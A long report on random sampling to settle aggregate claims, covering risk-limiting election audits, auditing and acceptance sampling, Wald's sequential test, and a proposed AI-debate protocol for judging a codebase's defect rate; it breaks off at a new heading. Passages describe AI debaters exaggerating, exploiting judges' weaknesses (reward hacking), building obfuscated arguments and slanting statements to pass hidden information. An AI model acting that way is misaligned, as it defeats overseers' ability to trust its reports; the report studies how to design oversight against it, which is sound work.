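Election officials can check a result with a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008. After voting machines count the paper ballots and report a winner, officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine result.

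*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits* (Mark Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 10%, if the reported winner actually lost, there is at least a 90% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count. The chance that a confirmed winner actually lost is a different figure, because it also depends on how often machine counts produce the wrong winner.

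A correct result is safe in either case, provided that people count accurately by hand. Bad luck in the draw can force officials into an unnecessary full count, which takes time and money but does not change the winner. The officials may also keep drawing ballots after a disappointing start, because the statistical test allows for repeated looks at the evidence. GAO generally forbids its auditors to extend a sample in this way unless they planned for it in advance.

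Before drawing a sample, officials prepare a ballot manifest, a list of every container or batch of ballots and the number in each. If the first batch has 300 ballots and the second has 250, ballot 420 is the 120th ballot in the second batch. Lindeman and Stark want officials to build the manifest without relying on the voting system, because if the system missed a box of ballots, a manifest based on its records would leave that box out of the audit too.

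The officials complete the manifest before choosing the seed, so nobody can arrange the boxes to suit the draw. Colorado's election rules require a seed of at least 20 digits, which members of the public help to generate by rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, so anyone with the seed and the manifest can check the selection. The public rolls also prevent officials from trying several seeds in private, which the Medicare rules leave possible.

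A narrow margin requires a larger sample. If the reported result is 60% to 40%, a random sample soon shows a clear lead, but at 51% to 49% a small sample could easily favour either candidate, even when the machines counted perfectly. The second column below gives the average number of draws under BRAVO, a method Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. The figures assume two candidates, a 10% risk limit and an accurate reported count.

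| Reported result | Draws when officials only read the ballots | Draws when they compare each ballot with the machine's record of it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | about 120 | about 24 |
| 55% to 45% | about 470 | about 48 |
| 52% to 48% | about 2,900 | about 120 |
| 51% to 49% | about 11,600 | about 240 |

When officials only read the ballots, halving the margin roughly quadruples the work. The work only doubles in the third column, which uses Lindeman and Stark's rule for a comparison audit that finds no discrepancies. A comparison audit needs equipment that can match each paper ballot to its electronic record. It is more efficient because the machine has already recorded an interpretation of every ballot, and each match is evidence that the whole count is accurate.

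A very small margin can require a very large sample, as Georgia's audit of the 2020 presidential election shows. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of five million, or roughly 0.3 percentage points. Officials would have needed nearly 600,000 draws on average under the BRAVO formula. They instead counted all the ballots by hand, which put Biden's lead at 12,284 votes. During the hand count, four counties found more than 5,000 ballots that they had left out of the original count, a serious mistake but too small to change the winner.

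### What the parties argue about next

Georgia's hand count gave strong evidence that the machines had not reversed the result on the paper ballots. The Trump campaign requested a machine recount, which again found that Biden had won, and filed a lawsuit claiming that thousands of ineligible people had voted. The dispute had shifted from whether the ballots were counted correctly to which ballots should have been counted at all. No sample of ballots could settle that, because a ballot does not show whether the person who cast it was eligible.

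The parties can also dispute whether the records being sampled are accurate. In *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (2020), Appel, DeMillo and Stark examine machines, used by most voters in Georgia, that print a voter's choices on paper. If a machine prints the wrong choice and the voter doesn't notice, an audit will confirm the wrong vote, and so will a full hand count.

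In Medicare cases, the parties often argue about how to judge a single item. Arnall Golden Gregory describes an Alabama case in which a hospice company's doctors had certified that patients were terminally ill, and the government's expert disagreed. The judge held that a difference of opinion between doctors was not enough to prove a claim false. A larger sample would not have helped the government, because it would only have added more such disagreements. *Statistical Sampling in False Claims Act Litigation*, by Stomberg, Blackburn and Ahn, accordingly treats measurement error as a separate problem from variation between samples.

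A public draw from an agreed list can settle whether one side picked the examples, and a large enough sample can settle the defect rate if both sides agree on what counts as a defect. Alice and Bob could easily use a manifest and dice as election auditors do. A full count would be much harder for them because they have a single judge, whereas Georgia had county workers who could read five million ballots in about a week. If a sample left their dispute undecided, they would need some other rule for ending it.

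## How would a debate over a defect rate run, step by step?

Alice and Bob need a procedure that reaches a verdict without a full count. No published debate system appears to provide one for defect rates, though several use random draws in other ways. The eight steps below are therefore this report's own proposal, which combines the auditors' sampling rules with short debates about single functions.

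1. Alice and Bob freeze one version of the codebase and list its 12,000 functions, so that Alice can't repair a function after the draw.
2. They define a defect and write down how the definition applies to some borderline examples.
3. Alice states a tolerable rate of 2%, and Bob states a rival rate of 5%.
4. They fix a sample of 400 functions and a limit of 12 defects, so that a codebase at Alice's rate would usually pass and one at Bob's would usually fail.
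5. A random draw that neither of them controls picks the 400 functions.
6. Bob examines the 400 and names the ones he disputes. The others count as sound.
7. Alice and Bob argue briefly about each disputed function, and the judge rules on it.
8. The judge counts the defects. Alice's claim stands if there are 12 or fewer and fails if there are more.

Bob has to state his own rate in step 3. If he only denied the claimed rate, the two sides would be left arguing over whether the codebase has 240 defective functions or 241, which no small sample can settle.

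### Agreeing on what counts as a defect

Alice and Bob could add examples like these to their definition of a defect as a violated specification:

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Returns the wrong total for an empty order, which the specification permits | Defective |
| Crashes on a negative quantity, which the specification forbids | Sound |
| Gives the right answer slowly, and the specification sets no time limit | Sound |
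| Gives a wrong answer only because it calls another function that is defective | Sound, since the defect belongs to the other function |

The last ruling has a large effect on the rate. Without it, one faulty date function could make hundreds of other functions count as defective, and the rate would depend heavily on how often programmers had reused the date function.

Some unexpected cases will still come up. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debating physics problems sometimes disagreed about what a problem meant. The experimenters added a "question-definer", who answers questions about the wording without seeing the debate. Alice and Bob could use one too, since someone who doesn't know which side a ruling would help has little reason to favour either.

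Barnes and Christiano also found that a debater could make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and letting the opponent question that copy, which has no record of the later debate. Alice could commit to a specification for every function before the draw, and a copy of her would be saved at that point. If Bob later found that a function fails on an empty list, he could ask the copy whether the specification permits empty lists.

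### A worked run

Suppose the debate produces these numbers:

| Stage | Functions |
|---|---|
| In the codebase | 12,000 |
| Drawn at random | 400 |
| Not disputed by Bob | 370 |
| Disputed by Bob | 30 |
| Ruled sound after a debate | 21 |
| Ruled defective after a debate | 9 |

Nine defects is within the limit of 12, so Alice's claim stands. The sample's defect rate is 2.25%, slightly above the 2% she stated, but a codebase at exactly 2% would often produce nine defects in 400 by chance. The verdict means the sample fits Alice's claim much better than Bob's, but it does not prove that the true rate is below 2%. A rate of 3% would still be quite consistent with the result.

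The judge ruled on 30 functions, which takes five hours at ten minutes each, compared with about 67 hours for the whole sample and 2,000 for the codebase. The judge could have stopped after rejecting 18 of the 30 disputes, because at most 12 could then succeed, which is enough to decide for Alice. If the disputes came up in random order, that would happen after about 25 rulings on average. If Bob had disputed only 12 functions, the judge would not have needed to rule on any.

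Most of the saving comes from accepting 370 functions because Bob did not challenge them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a similar rule when it applies debate to a trained system, in that people trust the system's output as long as the opposing system points out no flaw. The rule depends on the opponent's ability to find and prove flaws. If Bob's rate of 5% were correct, the sample would contain about 20 defective functions, and he would have to find and prove 13 of them. If he managed only three in five, he would reach 12 on average, and Alice's false claim would survive more often than not.

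Elasky and colleagues tested how much the opponent's ability matters. They had weaker AI judges assess stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they give good reason to test Bob's ability before relying on his silence.

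One such test would be to hide functions with known defects among the 400, see how many of them Bob reports, and leave them out of the final count. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes an earlier protocol that checks a single untrusted system in this way. The verifier, who has the judge's role, mixes items with known answers into a larger set and rejects the system's work if it gets any of them wrong. Measuring the share of defects Bob misses would be more useful than rejecting his work over a single miss, since even a capable Bob will overlook some.

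### Burden of proof for a single function

Bob should normally have to prove that a disputed function is defective, because he can do so with a single witness, while Alice would have to rule out every possible failure to prove the function sound. AI systems also report many bugs that don't exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI-generated bug reports, cites a false-positive rate of about 28% in one single-model search for security flaws. The system's critics are told to refute each bug report if they can, and Alice has the same incentive in the debate.

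A debate about one function can be short. Bob presents his witness, Alice replies, and the judge runs the function on Bob's input. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a longer exchange, and that removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's accuracy. Alice should probably still have one reply, because Bob has no reason to mention that his input is forbidden.

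As in an audit, a function that nobody can assess would count as defective, but Alice could first offer other evidence. The External Reporting Board gives the example of a customer who does not confirm a debt, where the auditor may instead check whether the customer later paid it. Similarly, Alice might use old test results to show what a function without a specification was supposed to do.

This rule needs a limit in a debate, because Bob could try to make a sound function look impossible to assess. Alice should lose the point only if something she was responsible for supplying is missing. If the material is complete but the judge finds Bob's argument too confusing to follow, Bob has not proved his case and the function should count as sound.

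Alice and Bob should also agree in advance which entries, such as placeholders with no code, they will replace with the next one on the random list. Otherwise Alice could get her worst functions replaced by claiming that they are placeholders.

If Alice admits a defect but calls it an anomaly, the burden of proof is on her, as in an audit, and Bob could refute her by showing one more function with the same fault. Even if she proves the defect is an anomaly, there is a good case for counting it. Her claim is about how many functions are defective, and a function with an unusual fault is still defective. A random sample includes unusual faults roughly in proportion to their number, so leaving them out would make the estimate too low.

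### How close published protocols come

Canetti and colleagues come closest to describing such a debate. Their verifier wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate, but checking a single answer may require an expensive experiment. The verifier draws a random sample and asks two competing systems for the correct answer to each item. If they disagree, the verifier checks one disputed item and from then on trusts whichever system was right about it.

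This would reduce the judge's work from 30 rulings to one, but it assumes that one of the two systems is honest and correct throughout. In the worked run, Bob is right about nine functions and wrong about 21. If the judge checked one of the 30 at random and trusted the winner on the rest, the judge would have a 30% chance of accepting all of Bob's objections. The count would then be 30 defects, and Alice's claim would fail. Separate rulings take more work, but they allow each side to be right about some functions and wrong about others.

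*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses random selection inside a debate about a research project. Alice might claim that two thirds of the published papers on a subject support one of her assumptions, and mark which ones. Bob picks one of the marked papers at random, and Alice loses if it doesn't support her. Bob doesn't need to know which paper is weak, but to be sure of winning, Alice must be able to judge every paper correctly. In the codebase example, Alice knows roughly how many functions are defective but not which ones, so she needs a procedure that allows a limited number of defects.

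In a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters argue directly about a probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the protocol step by step. One debater estimates the chance that a step in a computation produces a particular result. If the other debater objects, the judge samples that step many times and compares the average with the estimate. The samples are repeated answers to one question, for example from human raters who do not always agree, whereas Alice and Bob need answers about 400 different functions.

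Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, let the debaters choose their own examples. In their scenario, a politician asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage raised or lowered productivity. Each can easily find a few favourable cases, so the politician puts all possible cases in a random order and favours the economist who presents the higher-ranked case. An economist who presents a false example loses at once. If one side has 32 true examples and the other has eight, the first has the top-ranked example 80% of the time.

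That works well for finding out which side has more examples, but Alice and Bob already agree that most functions are sound. If Alice presented sound functions and Bob defective ones, Alice would nearly always win, because she would have the top-ranked function 98% of the time at a defect rate of 2% and 95% of the time at 5%.

### Rewarding accurate rates

Training the debaters simply to win would encourage them to exaggerate. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says so while the other says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever debater gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. For the codebase, this would mean rewarding Alice for saying that about one of the 12,000 functions is defective when 240 are.

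The limit of 12 defects has a similar weakness. If the true rate were 1.5%, Alice would pass about 99% of the time, whether she had described the rate as 1.5% or 0.1%.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability it believes. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater who gives a claim probability q scores ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. All scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

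| Outcome | How often | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| Claim is false | 2% | −3.91 | −9.21 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The exaggerator still does better 98% of the time, but only by a tiny amount, and loses far more in the other 2%. If the true probability is p and a debater answers q, the average score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p, so no other answer can beat the truth on average. Debaters therefore have to train for the highest expected score, since training for the most wins would favor the exaggerator again.

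The same rule can score a stated defect rate r. Each function that counts as defective adds ln r to the score, and each sound one adds ln(1 − r). The totals for nine defects in 400 functions are as follows.

| Stated defect rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | −49.6 |
| 2% | −43.1 |
| 5% | −47.0 |
| 10% | −61.9 |

Alice's 2% beats Bob's 5% by 3.9 points, meaning the sample is about 50 times as likely at her rate as at his. If she had claimed 0.5% to impress the judge, she would have scored worse than Bob. Bob would have lost points by raising his claim to 10%. Scoring the debate this way would require Alice to give her best estimate of the rate as well as the ceiling she is defending. It would also require the judge to rule on all 30 disputes, because the score depends on the exact count.

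A scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome, but Bob can influence it by choosing which functions to dispute. With stated rates of 2% and 5%, each extra function that the judge rules defective improves his score relative to Alice's by about 0.95 points. He would therefore gain by disputing all 400, since the judge might wrongly rule some of them defective. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them.

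The rules could limit disputes by deducting points for each one. Barnes and Christiano deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing which point to argue next, to stop debaters from returning endlessly to the same question. If Bob lost 0.2 points per dispute, he would gain only by disputing functions with at least a 21% chance of a ruling in his favour. In the worked run, he would lose 6 points for 30 disputes and gain about 8.5 from the nine he won. A much larger deduction would save the judge more work but would lead Bob to ignore real defects that he wasn't sure he could prove.

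### What an auditor can do that a judge can't

An auditor is a trained investigator who can ask for more records, interview staff and follow up on anything that looks odd. The judge in a debate may have less expertise than either debater and mostly sees what they choose to show. An auditor who overlooks a problem in one invoice may notice it in the next, but if Bob overlooks a defect, the judge never looks at that function.

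The judge may also fail to check what Bob does report. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges verified answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Requiring the judge to run every witness would help with code, but a contradiction between two scenes in a novel is harder to test mechanically.

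Even when the judge rules accurately, the debaters have some control over what the judge learns. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater can slant its statements slightly to convey information unrelated to the question, without much effect on its chance of winning. Over many rounds, this information can add up. Bob might present all his disputes about the payment code first, each of them reasonable, and convince the judge that this part of the codebase is especially bad. Developers could prevent this by giving each disputed function to a different judge. But then no single judge would see when several defects had the same cause, which auditors have to look for.

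## How many items must be examined?

Alice and Bob's plan to examine 400 functions and allow at most 12 defects follows from what they want the sample to settle. Ruling out a high defect rate can take as few as 59 functions, but telling two similar rates apart can take thousands. The calculations below assume that the judge rules correctly on every function, so they cover only sampling risk.

### When the sample contains no defects

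Suppose a share p of the functions is defective. A function picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so a random sample of n functions contains no defects with probability (1 − p)^n. At a defect rate of 5%, ten random functions are all sound about 60% of the time, but 59 are all sound only 4.8% of the time. If a judge examines 59 random functions and finds no defects, then either the rate is below 5% or a result with less than a one in 20 chance has occurred.

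For another defect rate p, requiring (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05 gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* solves the same equation for p to show how common a side effect could be when no patient in a small trial has had it. The last column below accounts for the judge never drawing the same function twice.

| Defect rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Sound functions needed, very large codebase | Sound functions needed, codebase of 12,000 |
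|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 148 |
| 1% | 299 | 295 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,650 |

For a 5% rate, GAO's 58 items fall one short of the formula, and HUD OIG's 65 are a few more than it requires.

For small p, the sample size is roughly 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. A sample of n items with no defects therefore rules out rates above about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report that none of their patients has had a complication. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3%. They give the rule for samples above 30. At 30, it gives a limit of 10%, close to the exact limit of 9.5%.

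### Why the size of the codebase hardly matters

A larger codebase does not need a proportionally larger sample, though many people expect it to. The chance that a draw finds a defect depends on the share of remaining functions that are defective, and removing a few functions barely changes that share. If 240 of 12,000 functions are defective, the first draw has a 2% chance of finding one. After 149 draws that find only sound functions, 240 of the remaining 11,851 are defective, and the chance is 2.03%. In a codebase of a million functions with the same defect rate, the chance would change even less.

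Population size begins to matter when the sample is a large part of the population. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992) tells auditors to ignore population size until the sample exceeds 5% of it. In one of its examples, auditors want a 95% chance of finding at least one error if five of 500 records are wrong. They need 225 records, well below the 299 that the formula gives for a 1% rate, because 225 is nearly half the population. GAO calls this discovery sampling and suggests it for problems such as fraud, where even a low rate would be intolerable. It works for rare defects as a group, but a sample of 2,650 would miss a single critical defect among the 12,000 functions more than three-quarters of the time.

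Industrial tables call for larger samples from larger batches because a mistake about a larger batch costs more, and a larger sample gives a more precise answer. One table that GAO reprints calls for 180 items from a batch of 2,500 and 955 from a batch of 75,000. With 180 items, the factory has at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 5.8% defective, and with 955 it has the same protection against a batch that is only 3.7% defective.

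### The cost of demanding a perfect sample

Alice could try to prove her claim of at most 2% by having the judge examine 149 random functions and find no defects, but she would usually fail even if the claim were true. If the true rate were 1%, half of what she allows, the sample would contain a defect 78% of the time, and she would lose the debate. To pass 19 times out of 20, she could have only about four defective functions among the 12,000 in her codebase.

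An honest Alice would respond by making weaker claims or refusing the test. A developer could also repair nearly every defect, which would improve the code, but the test would then no longer be about the 2% defect rate that both sides agreed to tolerate.

### Limiting both kinds of error

A fairer plan has to let Alice pass if the rate is 2% and stop her if it is 5%. Manufacturers have the same problem with deliveries of parts. They call the risk of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary values are 5% and 10%. Alice and Bob have equal standing, so 5% for both risks is a natural choice.

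If the judge examines n functions and allows up to c defects, a codebase with defect rate p passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i functions from n. The task is to find the smallest n for which some c gives at least 95% at p = 0.02 and at most 5% at p = 0.05. The answer is 386 functions with up to 12 defects, and each side then has a 4.9% risk of losing wrongly. With 385 functions, Bob's risk would be just over 5%. Rounding up to 400 and keeping the limit at 12, as Alice and Bob did, helps Bob a little: Alice loses wrongly 6.2% of the time and Bob 3.6%.

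The table shows how often a codebase would pass this test, compared with two tests that allow no defects.

| True defect rate | 59 functions, no defects allowed | 149 functions, no defects allowed | 386 functions, 12 defects allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| 3% | 17% | 1% | 62% |
| 4% | 9% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 5% | 5% | under 0.1% | 5% |

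At a true rate of 3%, both debaters are wrong and the verdict depends largely on luck. GAO warns auditors against such plans partly for that reason. A factory that buys parts every week worries little about a moderately bad batch, but an auditor looks at one set of records, and a moderately bad set could be a sign of fraud. If a 3% defect rate would matter to the people relying on the codebase, Bob should defend 3%, not 5%.

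That would need a much larger sample. For a risk of 5% on each side, the size is approximately

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]²

where p₁ is Alice's rate, p₂ is Bob's, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal curve. For 2% against 5% this gives 385, one short of the exact answer. The margin between the two rates is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, which is why halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample, as it does when officials read ballots. *Attribute Sampling Plans* has an example with a batch of 500. Telling 5% from 15% takes 51 items, and telling 5% from 8% takes 226, although the buyer accepts a 20% risk in both cases.

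Suppose Alice claims 1% and Bob claims 1.5%. For a very large codebase, the formula gives a sample of about 5,300 functions, with about 65 defects allowed. This is far more than 5% of the 12,000 functions in their codebase, so GAO's correction applies. Dividing the sample size n by 1 + n/N, where N is the population, reduces the sample to about 3,700 functions, nearly a third of the codebase. At ten minutes each, examining them would take more than 600 hours, compared with 64 hours for the 386-function plan. Alice and Bob could examine far fewer if she labelled every function sound or defective before the draw, as in the protocol by Li and colleagues, because each wrong label would then count against her.

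### Examining one function at a time

A fixed sample is often wasteful. If the first 27 functions include four defects, a rate of 2% already looks very unlikely, and there is little reason to examine another 359. One remedy is to sample in two stages. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer who would otherwise inspect 134 items starts with 88. The buyer accepts the batch if at most one is defective, rejects it if four or more are, and inspects another 88 if two or three are. The risks of error are about the same as with the single sample or slightly lower, and a batch with 1% defective needs only about 106 inspections on average.

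*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that can stop after any item. The judge tracks the probability of the results so far at Bob's rate (5%) divided by their probability at Alice's (2%). This ratio starts at 1. Each sound function multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and each defective one multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. To keep the risk of wrongly ruling against either side at about 5%, the judge rules for Bob if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and for Alice if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise the judge examines another function.

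A defect moves the ratio much further than a sound function does, because defects are rare at both rates but two and a half times as common at Bob's. Alice wins after 95 sound functions in a row, and each defect adds about 30 to the number she needs. Bob needs at least four defects to win, and four are enough if they come early.

| Defects so far | Alice wins after this many functions in all | Bob wins if his latest defect is within the first |
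|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | not possible |
| 1 | 126 | not possible |
| 2 | 156 | not possible |
| 3 | 187 | not possible |
| 4 | 217 | 27 functions |
| 5 | 248 | 57 functions |
| 6 | 278 | 88 functions |

Engineers use the same method to test equipment. RAC, a reliability centre of the US Defense Department, gives the example of testing whether at least 90.5% of a type of device survive 20 hours or at most 81.9% do. Because the two rates are higher and the accepted risks larger, the device passes after 20 survivals in a row and fails after four failures in a row.

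By Wald's approximation, Alice and Bob's test would need about 220 functions on average if the true rate were 2%, and about 160 if it were 5%. The real averages are somewhat higher, because the last defect usually carries the ratio past 19. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer observations on average at either of the two rates. Their proof does not cover rates in between. At about 3.3%, the ratio tends to move neither up nor down, so the test needs more than 300 functions on average, and some runs need well over 386. A debate would therefore need a maximum length and a rule for what happens at that limit.

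*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to an AI model, has secretly substituted another model. A sequential test much like Wald's caught a swap between two sizes of the same model after about 28 queries on average, and a swap to an unrelated model after about 68. When only a setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers was changed, the test almost never reached a conclusion within its 200-query limit.

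In a debate, the judge would also make fewer rulings. Bob disputed 30 of 400 functions, so 220 functions would contain about 16 disputes. The judge must take the functions in the order they were drawn, because if Bob could choose the order, he would put his four best disputes first and win within minutes.

### Why nobody may stop an ordinary test early

Bob can't get the same advantage from an ordinary test by checking the results after every function and stopping when they look bad enough, because repeated checking makes him more likely to win when Alice's claim is true. Suppose the true rate is exactly 2%, so her claim is true, and Bob stops as soon as the number of defects would be significant at the 5% level in a sample of that size planned in advance. He would win with one defect in the first two functions, two in the first 18, or three in the first 41. Each of these has a chance of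 5% or less, but after only 41 functions the chance that at least one has happened is about 10%, twice the risk that Alice accepted.

A tester who keeps checking in this way is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

Wald's test allows a check after every function because its limits already account for all the checks. If the true rate is 2%, the next function multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.98 with probability 0.98 and by 2.5 with probability 0.02, so the average multiplier is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. Because the ratio is positive, starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, it has at most a one in 19 chance (5.3%) of ever reaching 19, however many functions Bob examines. A limit of 20 would lower this to 5%. Zhou and colleagues describe such a test as a series of bets. Bob starts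 with one dollar and bets against Alice's claim at fair odds, and the judge rejects the claim if Bob ever holds 20 dollars.

Some statisticians think the stopping rule should not matter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies Bayesian methods to tests of language models, relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior (the beliefs held before seeing the data). The reason for stopping changes neither. The argument follows from its premises, but Alice and Bob would have to agree on a prior, and each would want a favourable one. A Bayesian conclusion also does not guarantee that Alice will wrongly lose at most 5% of her debates, which is what matters if developers train her on the verdicts. Even the Bayesian method fails if someone picks later items based on earlier results, or if the model changes during the test.

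### Functions from the same file

The sample sizes so far assume that the judge draws each function separately from the whole list. Drawing whole files, which GAO calls cluster sampling, might be more convenient, because anyone who examines a function first has to understand the file around it. But functions in the same file tend to be alike, so the judge learns less from the second bad one than from the first. Auditors avoid blocks of neighbouring items for the same reason.

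Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two functions from the same file are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if every file is either entirely sound or entirely defective. Drawing m functions from each file multiplies the necessary sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 functions per file and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the required sample rises from 400 functions to 1,160, drawn from 58 files. A sample of 400 functions from 20 files would give only as much information as about 138 functions drawn independently. With 20 functions per file, the required sample would be about 550 at ρ = 0.02 and 4,200 at ρ = 0.5.

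Drawing whole files can still take less time. Suppose the codebase has 600 files of 20 functions each, and it takes an hour to understand a file and ten minutes to examine a function. Examining 400 functions drawn separately would involve about 295 files and take about 360 hours, while examining all 1,160 functions in 58 files would take about 250 hours. But Alice and Bob would have to estimate ρ first, perhaps from a small preliminary sample, and an estimate that is too low would leave them with more sampling risk than they agreed to.

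As with Medicare claims, clustered defects do no harm if the judge draws functions separately. Wald's test is more fragile in practice because the judge might work through the code file by file. One bad file at the start could then put four defective functions among the first 27 and end the debate in Bob's favour. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that defects occur randomly and independently. It also advises inspectors to count an item once, as good or bad, if they suspect that one defect in it has led to others. Alice and Bob already do this, because they count defective functions rather than bugs.

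### A recent audit with no errors

An audit of mathematics problems shows how much the treatment of related items can matter. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns an existing competition problem into a small program that produces new versions with different numbers or wording and calculates the answer to each. Test-makers can then replace problems that AI models may have seen in training, provided the new answers are right.

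Six auditors with PhDs solved 220 problems without seeing the programs, then compared their answers with the calculated ones. Eleven of the problems restated the originals, so the error-rate calculation excludes them. The auditors accepted all 209 of the others. By the formula for a sample with no defects, this rules out an error rate above 1.4% at 95% confidence.

But the 209 problems came from only 149 programs. Sixty programs supplied two problems each, and a mistake in one of those programs could easily have spoiled both. If each program counts once, the limit is 2.0%. This is the most cautious assumption, equivalent to a ρ of 1, while 1.4% assumes a ρ of 0. The right limit is probably between the two, which are close here because no program supplied more than two problems. If 11 programs had supplied 19 problems each, the same 209 clean results would have given a limit of 1.4% with a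 ρ of 0 and 24% with a ρ of 1.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that test-makers can use new problems of this kind without review. At the 2.0% limit, up to 20 in every 1,000 new problems could still be flawed, which may be acceptable for comparing AI models but would not be for a school examination. The auditors do not seem to have been lenient, since they rejected about a quarter of the 2,299 candidates at the first attempt when the system altered problems to make them harder. The limit applies only to new problems from the sources they audited, so it does not cover the 2,638 new versions of simpler school problems, which had passed automatic checks but no expert audit.

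## Which aggregate claims can sampling settle, according to the theory of debate?

The sample sizes so far assume that Alice tells the judge nothing about individual functions before the draw. Theorists of debate have worked out how much less the judge would have to check if Alice first committed to an answer about every function. The reduction depends on how many of those answers would have to be false for her overall claim to be false. If the number is large, a modest random check will probably expose a false claim. If a single false answer is enough, random checking is hardly better than checking everything.

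### When neither debater can find the flaw

A debate takes very little of the judge's time if Bob can find any flaw that exists, which requires the debaters to know where the flaw is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a figure of about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the question is. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the halving procedure, where fourteen rounds were enough for 12,000 functions.

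In experiments with people debating physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument. To make one, the dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater keeps adding sub-claims of this kind until some are false and together they are enough to support the wrong answer.

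Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who says it has none can split the claim into two statements, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that the test is much easier to verify than the factors are to find. They found no such difference in the physics arguments. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two of them had around 20 to 30 statements and were still far from complete, and the judge often needed to be at least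 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater.

Alice and Bob could run into the same problem. Suppose 600 functions are defective and neither debater knows which. In the halving procedure, Bob has to name a half of the list that exceeds its allowance, but he can only guess, up to fourteen times in a row. This amounts to drawing one function at random, so he would end on a defective function about 5% of the time, and Alice's false claim would stand the rest of the time.

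Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. This is possible if the argument is short, or if it is robust, meaning that it is correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. A claim about a defect rate is more likely to be robust, since a mistake about one function usually doesn't make the claim false.

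*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a possible remedy, in which Bob challenges Alice to solve similar problems that he has made with known answers. For the codebase, he could put bugs into copies of some functions and see whether Alice notices them. If she can't, the judge has a reason to doubt her claims about the originals. The method works for some kinds of problem but not others.

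### Asking Bob for probabilities

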